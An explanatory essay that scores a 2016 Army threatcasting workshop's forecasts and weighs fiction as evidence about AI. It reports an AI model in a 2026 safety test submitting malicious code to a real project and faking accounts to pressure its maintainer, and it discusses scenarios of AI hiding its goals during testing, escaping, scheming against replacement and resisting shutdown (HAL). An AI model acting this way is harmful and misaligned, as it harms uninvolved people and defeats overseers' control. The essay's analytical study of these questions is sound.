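Johnson later moved to Arizona State University, where he directed a laboratory for threatcasting, a workshop method in which participants use stories to model threats about ten years ahead and then work back to what people could do now. *A Widening Attack Plain* (Johnson, 2017) gives the results of a two-day workshop that the Army Cyber Institute hosted at West Point in August 2016. The 25 participants included soldiers, academics, a New York police officer and Chris Claremont, who wrote *X-Men* comics.

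The participants first heard expert briefings on subjects such as supply chains, terrorists' use of technology and the psychology of threats. They split into small teams, which rolled dice to choose one point from each of seven sets of briefing notes. Each team combined its seven points into a story about a person in a particular place who experiences a threat, usually in 2026. The teams then worked backward from the imagined event. They listed "gates", meaning actions the Army could take, and "flags", meaning outside events that would show the threat was getting closer. They also set milestones for four and eight years ahead. The workshop produced 14 stories, which participants searched for common themes.

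The story that opens the report shows the kind of chain they were looking for. Terrorists want to bring a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material, through the port of New York. They wait until two of the port's three radiation scanners break down. The spare parts are in a Pennsylvania warehouse, and the terrorists use millions of hacked refrigerators to order milk for express delivery. The milk is more profitable to deliver, so the supply chain software delays the parts. The port switches to inspecting a few containers by hand, which gives the bomb a 90% chance of getting through.

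Johnson drew one of his two main warnings, "Efficiency is easy to hack", from several such stories. An attacker who knows what an automated system is designed to maximize can use that goal against it. Johnson's other warning was that attackers would weaponize AI and data, for example by feeding false information to machines that act on it.

### The forecast for 2026

Johnson writes that no single future in the report is correct and that the value is in the patterns. But he also states plainly what "will" happen within ten years, and Arizona State University's *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?* (2019) refers to "forecasted threats". Some readers took the stories as forecasts. A column in IT Business Edge's *Threatcasting 2026* described the method as a way of predicting the future and included the joke that many people wouldn't live to see 2027 if the report was correct. It is therefore fair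 to score the claims for accuracy, though a detail in a story was not necessarily a forecast.

The claim that attackers would use AI as a weapon proved correct. Anthropic describes an espionage campaign it disrupted in 2025, in which the attackers had an AI agent orchestrate their techniques. They used about as many techniques as a medium-risk attacker, but the company gave the campaign its maximum risk score. People still disagree about how typical such campaigns are. Sims's article on the outlook for 2026 quotes a security analyst who thinks AI matters more for scaling up deception than for autonomous attacks.

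Later events also bore out the claim about weaponized data. In one workshop story, false GPS signals steer a Filipino fishing boat into the hands of the Chinese navy. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, and the maritime data firm Windward blamed GPS interference. In another story, hackers steal DNA records from a gym in Bahrain to target people of mixed descent. In 2023 a hacker who had broken into accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe advertised lists of customers with Jewish or Chinese ancestry. Each event involved the same kind of attack as its story, though not every detail matches.

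But these were easy forecasts. Johnson's report notes that in 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce a bombing at the White House, briefly wiping $136 billion off the stock market. The team that wrote the fishing story noted that nearly all the technology for the attack they imagined already existed.

The most impressive correct forecast is in the appendix, which says that machines will "routinely" pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. This was far from obvious in 2016. The same passage says that people will need tools to determine whether a human produced a piece of data. In 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona.

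Some other claims were wrong. One team estimated that home 3D printers able to make any replacement part were about ten years away. In the story about the bomb, self-driving trucks are common by 2025, but in reality they ran on only a few routes. In other stories, hospitals hand pain control over to robots and a technology company virtually runs Michigan. No terrorists have smuggled a dirty bomb into New York or taken control of self-driving cars across the country. Two stories can't be checked yet because one is set at the 2028 Olympics and the other in 2050.

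Several claims are too vague to score. One is that efficient systems are easier to attack, since Johnson doesn't say how much easier, or compared with what. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped the carmaker's production for more than a month, shows how costly disruption can be for a tightly run manufacturer, but not that efficiency let the attackers in. Sims reports findings that most serious intrusions now begin with stolen credentials, which an attacker can use without knowing what a system maximizes. The report also assumes that hacking grows "linearly" while attack and defense stay in balance, but it gives no measure of either, and the participants questioned the assumption.

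The flags were not useful as warnings either. One was a reversal of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. American regulators repealed the rule in 2017 and restored it in 2024, and a court struck it down in 2025, although Johnson had written that there is no going back after a flag. Another flag was a hack that made people doubt an election, but hackers had already published emails stolen from the Democratic Party before the workshop met.

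The report's overall hit rate would depend on how one divided the report into claims. Its general warnings did better than its specific ones, as one would expect, since more events can make a general warning come true.

### Harm that no attacker intended

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No hostile hacker was directing the model. The institute described the episode that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and said that no harm had resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

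Almost all the workshop's stories have a human enemy. The worksheets made this likely, because they asked every team what the attackers, called the "Red Team", wanted to achieve and what they feared. The worksheets had no obvious place to describe a machine that did harm on its own.

"DetroitX" partly got around this. In a city run by automated systems, a teenager hacks the traffic lights so that he and his friends can race on green. This delays freight trains, which speed up dangerously to make up the lost time, and there are crashes. Nobody wanted the crashes, which happen because the city puts efficiency first. But the idea had a precedent in Kohno and Johnson's paper five years earlier, which mentions a teenager who hacked a train control system and caused an accident that injured 12 people. Also, the trains in "DetroitX" are only keeping to a schedule, while the model in the British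 test carried out an attack in several stages.

In "The Robot Pain Train", by contrast, home-care robots start hurting their patients, and everyone blames the robots until investigators discover that extremists tampered with the chips. A reader who used this story as a guide would look for a human saboteur whenever a machine misbehaved, which would have been a mistake in July 2026.

The participants came closer in discussion than in their fiction. According to notes from the final session, they warned that the main challenge of the next decade would be limited AI built to optimize particular tasks, and proposed a study of what could go wrong, with the 2010 stock market crash as an example. The concern was sound, although Mythos 5 is a much more general system than they had in mind. At the next year's workshop, where participants imagined 2027, the writer Sam Harris asked how people might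 build AI without losing control over it, according to a summary by Arizona State University (2019).

### From stories to decisions

Much of what the workshop got right was already in the expert briefings. Fernando Maymi of the Army Cyber Institute had listed misinformation as a weapon, automated decisions and the targeting of individuals. Sharon Rice, a supply chain expert, had explained that one small supplier can bring down a whole chain. Even the forecast about the Turing test first appears in a team's notes on the briefings, and the "DetroitX" team copied it onto its worksheet before writing its story.

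The stories added the idea that an enemy could exploit whatever a system is built to maximize, such as efficiency. As Johnson summarizes the briefings, none of them includes this idea. In a 2017 interview, *Brian David Johnson on Futurecasting, Threatcasting, and Building Our Children's Robots*, he said that it emerged from several of the stories. It is too vague to be a forecast but useful as a hypothesis. A logistics company could test it by feeding its own software a flood of fake milk orders and seeing which shipments get delayed.

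Little evidence suggests that the workshop changed anyone's decisions. *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017), the Army Cyber Institute's announcement of the report, promises more workshops and reports but names no policy, purchase or design that had changed. The report sets targets for 2020 and 2024, such as national cyber drills and security standards for household devices. The institute runs a series of drills with cities, called Jack Voltaic, but it held the first in 2016, before the report came out.

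Johnson told Farsight that the goal of imagining such futures is "to empower action". His examples in the interview were the colleague who left the meeting, a comic for the Army about quantum technology and another for the network company Cisco. In the Cisco comic, terrorists hack a supply chain to get a dirty bomb through a port and into Manhattan. The West Point participants had come up with that plot in 2016.

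## The objection to forecasting from fiction, and how writers' predictions scored

Readers who took the West Point stories as forecasts did what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, had warned against in 2007. He called the error generalizing from fictional evidence, meaning that people treat events in a story as evidence about the real world. He had noticed that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

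### One path through the future

Yudkowsky starts by noting that stories have to entertain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that nobody makes a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, although that may be much more probable than heroes repelling an invasion of monsters. A careful reader could try to correct for this bias, but Yudkowsky thinks the deeper problem is that a storyteller has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to several or admit to not knowing. He parodies a story written like a forecast, in which the hero boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

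These choices add up. Imagine a plot with seven steps. A company builds a very capable machine, the machine acquires an aim that nobody intended, it hides this during testing, it copies itself to outside computers, it earns money, it hires people, and nobody stops it in time. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of the whole plot is

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21.

A story in which every step is plausible would still be wrong roughly 80% of the time. Readers tend to miss this because a short label like "*The Matrix*" makes a long list of assumptions feel like one claim.

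The calculation counts against the exact plot more than against its ending, because a novel describes only one route to that ending and a forecaster has to add up the probabilities of all the routes. If half of the other 79% of futures reach the same ending by a different route, the ending has a probability of about 0.21 + 0.40, or 61%.

Yudkowsky also calls the scenario of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, a 100-bit proposition. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so 98 bits would cut 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities to four, and two more would leave one. He argues that nearly all the evidence is needed just to find a possibility worth considering, and that anyone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step.

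A story can also distort people's thinking even when they don't believe it. Nobody took shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the machines' attack in the *Terminator* films. Yet when Yudkowsky asked people to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they objected that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened. He caught himself making the same mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much smarter, Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the man had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the man didn't exist. He thinks the worst effect of borrowed stories is that people stop using their own imaginations.

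Most of his evidence for this effect is anecdotal. The experiments in which readers absorbed false facts from stories make it plausible, but they didn't test whether films shift people's estimates of what AI will do.

Isabella Hermann's *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020) gave scientists a similar warning. In Grba's summary of this line of criticism (*Insidious Imaginaries*, 2025), AI in fiction can supply metaphors for thinking about people and politics, but not valid foresight or assessments of technology, because it is drama made for a popular audience. Hermann also notes that the invention at the center of a science fiction story has to be imaginable within that story's world but need not be possible in ours. A film robot may therefore have a human face and human resentments because the plot is about servants and masters, and an engineer who took the resentment as a technical prediction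 would be misreading the film.

### When "science fiction" is used as a rebuttal

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a danger because it has appeared in a film. In Damon Knight's story "Thing of Beauty" (1958), a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition and wins. In 2022 an image made with the AI program Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. Anyone who dismissed the idea as science fiction in 1958 would have been wrong about its prospects.

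People who use the phrase often mean, more reasonably, that no one knows how present technology could lead to the danger, just as no one knows how it could lead to faster-than-light travel. But that is a claim about engineering, and the existence of a film doesn't affect whether it is true.

The pseudonymous writer skluug thinks that people worried about AI should stop denying the resemblance to *The Terminator*. They usually say that the film is about machines that hate humanity, while they worry about machines that harm people in pursuit of some other goal. But Skynet, the film's military AI, shows no hatred; it attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in the sequel it fights back when its operators try to shut it down. According to skluug, the film and the real concern rest on the same two premises: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals.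 Both premises are still plausible without the time travel. This is a good defense of the comparison, but the film adds nothing to the case for either premise.

Fiction can still suggest a possibility that people then test with other evidence. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. After a comet struck Jupiter and the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed, public interest helped win political support for tracking objects that might hit Earth. Astronomers could then estimate the odds of an impact by counting asteroids and calculating their orbits, without relying on the films.

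Yudkowsky's point about the 98 bits also applies here, since a film is a poor way to choose which possibility to test. One reply to his essay was that people who read no science fiction do worse, because they picture the future as the present with jetpacks. Someone who has read a hundred different futures, the reply argued, is less likely to mistake one of them for the only alternative. This supports reading widely, but it doesn't support any particular plot.

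### "Sable" and AI 2027

In 2025 Yudkowsky himself published a long story about an AI called Sable. It is one of the three parts of a book he wrote with Nate Soares. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI trained by anything like current methods will end up with alien goals and, once it is powerful enough, kill everyone.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that parables take the place of evidence throughout Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the chapter that makes the main argument, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, but found almost no research on real systems. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for proof from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behavior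 in today's AI as weak evidence about its real motives. By that reasoning, they write, a coworker's homemade cookies could be part of a plot to poison the office.

Readers who defended the book replied that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so people have to reason about them in advance. If a person can work out how an AI might fake good behavior during training, a smarter AI might work it out too. This reply is sound, but it establishes only a possibility, while the book's title claims a near certainty. The charge of unfalsifiability applies to the book's theory rather than its story. Sable would be a harmless illustration if the theory were well supported, but it can't make up for a lack of support. Yudkowsky's own rule implies the same, since a reader who finishes the story more afraid has learned nothing new about real machines.

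In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to write a story that events could prove wrong. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research, and has two endings. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they included dates and numbers that anyone could check. They kept their probabilities separate from the plot. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match people in all areas, but their median estimates were later. That November they added a note to correct readers who had taken the year in the title as a firm date, the kind of misreading Yudkowsky's argument would lead one to expect.

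AI 2027's first grades were mixed. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, though the team admitted some were easy because they were already true when the scenario was written. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, thought events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

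The latest grading, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from November 10, finds real progress ahead of the scenario. It starts from an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the speedup. Lifland and his colleagues calculate that AI alone is multiplying the pace by 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

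This grade covers one quantity, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The authors also graded their own work, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that their timelines lengthened during 2025 and shortened again early in 2026. Still, the scenario has done well compared with rival forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

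It is unclear how much the storytelling contributed to the forecast's accuracy, because the team also extrapolated trends, ran wargames and consulted experts, and Kokotajlo had already written a similar scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of his coauthors describes that earlier scenario as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years after he wrote it.

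### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Few science fiction writers have left predictions as easy to check as OpenBrain's. The largest attempt to score any of their predictions is *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), a report by the consultancy Arb Research on Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It concludes that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

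Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and skeptics had asked how accurate earlier thinkers' predictions had been. He chose the three writers by searching for the "Big Three" of science fiction, because they were famous for entertaining stories rather than correct forecasts. The choice may still favor good predictors, since writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly were less likely to become classics.

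Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them for predictions with software and by hand. Each prediction got 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually set a deadline using the author's average time horizon. It gave Clarke's undated predictions from 1960, for example, a deadline of 1997. Scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction rated 1 was already common knowledge, a 2 was the expert consensus, a 3 was speculative but in line with a trend, a 4 went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and a 5 had no trend to go on.

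In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky tabulates Arb's results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. His success rates exclude ambiguous cases, while the last column below counts them as misses.

| Technology predictions | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Rate with ambiguous cases as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
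| Clarke | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
| Heinlein | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |

Asimov's lead depends heavily on eight doubtful cases. The writers differ more clearly when difficulty is taken into account. Among all predictions rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, including those not solely about technology, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong.

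Karnofsky finds Asimov's record impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would study documents and read books on their phone screens. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. One of Heinlein's correct predictions, that nobody would travel in time, was a safe one. Karnofsky concludes that novelists' casual guesses did about as well as one might hope. He argues that today's AI forecasts, which take far more work, deserve consideration even if they are only as good as Asimov's. He concedes that there is no clear benchmark for a good score. Getting half of one's predictions right would be poor for coin tosses but remarkable for inventions that nobody else expected.

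Arb's project scored predictions that the writers made outside their fiction, though it included at least one sentence about an invented character, Halley Archer, who starts "antideath hormone therapy" at 92 in Clarke's book about 2019. Even a perfect record in the essays would not show that the fiction was reliable, because in an essay Asimov could say what he thought would happen, but in a novel he also needed a plot.

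### A stricter examiner

The programmer Dan Luu took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and got much worse results. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon, the highest scorer among those with enough checkable claims, at 10%. Admirers often credit Kurzweil with 86%. Luu got his 7% by grading a list of predictions that one admirer had cited as support for the 86%, so most of the gap comes from differences in grading.

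Luu also thinks that Arb graded too kindly and that Karnofsky then inflated the score by dropping near misses, which should have counted as misses. Arb also marked as clearly right some passages that aren't predictions. One only asks whether computers might make professional sports too predictable, and others say that something "may well" happen.

Some of Arb's notes support him. Clarke said that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, and Arb counted this as right with the comment "almost too vague to mean anything". Arb paid readers for corrections, and after one complaint it changed its rating from right to ambiguous for Heinlein's forecast that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft.

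The grading date also matters. Clarke's book about 2019 warned that computers would learn to program computers and that thousands of programmers would have to retrain. Arb marked this wrong. According to Lifland and his colleagues, by 2026 Anthropic's employees were estimating that AI made their coding four times as fast. A scorer who ignored the 2019 deadline might now mark Clarke's prediction right.

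Luu accepts that the three novelists clearly beat his futurists, even with the near misses counted against them. But he and Arb used different standards, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Luu attributes success to knowledge of the subject. The people he found accurate, such as the programmer Steve Yegge at about 50%, knew their fields in depth and studied their own mistakes, though Luu picked them from memory and admits this could bias the comparison. Nothing in either study suggests that writing fiction improves forecasts.

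Scoring that took less work would allow fairer comparisons. In January 2025 Jonny Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, tried OpenAI's o1 model on a newspaper article by Asimov. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. These scores were not fully independent of Arb's, because the model's were harsher at first and Spicer adjusted its instructions to bring them closer. He did not ask it to rate difficulty, which he expected to be harder to automate, and without those ratings a hit rate means little. Newer models could probably do much better, but someone would still have to decide whether a statement hedged with "may well" counts as a prediction.

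### Why striking matches prove little

Lists of correct predictions can mislead when they leave out the wrong ones. The Marginalian (2014) lists Asimov on online education, Douglas Adams on ebooks and Jules Verne's high-tech submarine, and concludes that "this many right answers can't be luck", but it includes no misses. Karnofsky's tables give Clarke 129 correct predictions and 148 wrong ones, so a list of only his successes could be long and impressive even though he was wrong more often than right. Hardly anyone retells the failures, but The Big Issue recalls one that Asimov told about himself. His story "Everest", in which nobody would ever climb the mountain, came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had reached the top.

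Stories about AI have a second problem that stories about submarines do not, because today's AI models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including fiction about AI. *AI 2027* describes how a model trained to predict internet text learns to imitate almost any author. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL turns on the crew when they discuss shutting it down. If a language model in a test schemes to avoid being replaced, the film may have been right about how intelligent machines behave, or the model may have learned the behavior from such stories.

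In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that training older Claude models on stories about AIs behaving well helped reduce misbehavior. They chose those stories for the purpose, so the result doesn't show how much a model absorbs from the novels and scripts scattered through its ordinary training data. Barnett and his colleagues consider models' blackmail and cheating typically human behavior, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares cite them as signs of alien drives.

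A model that copied HAL could do as much harm as one that worked out the same plan itself, so the resemblance is still worth investigating. But researchers would need to find the behavior in models that were never trained on such stories before they could credit the film with foresight.
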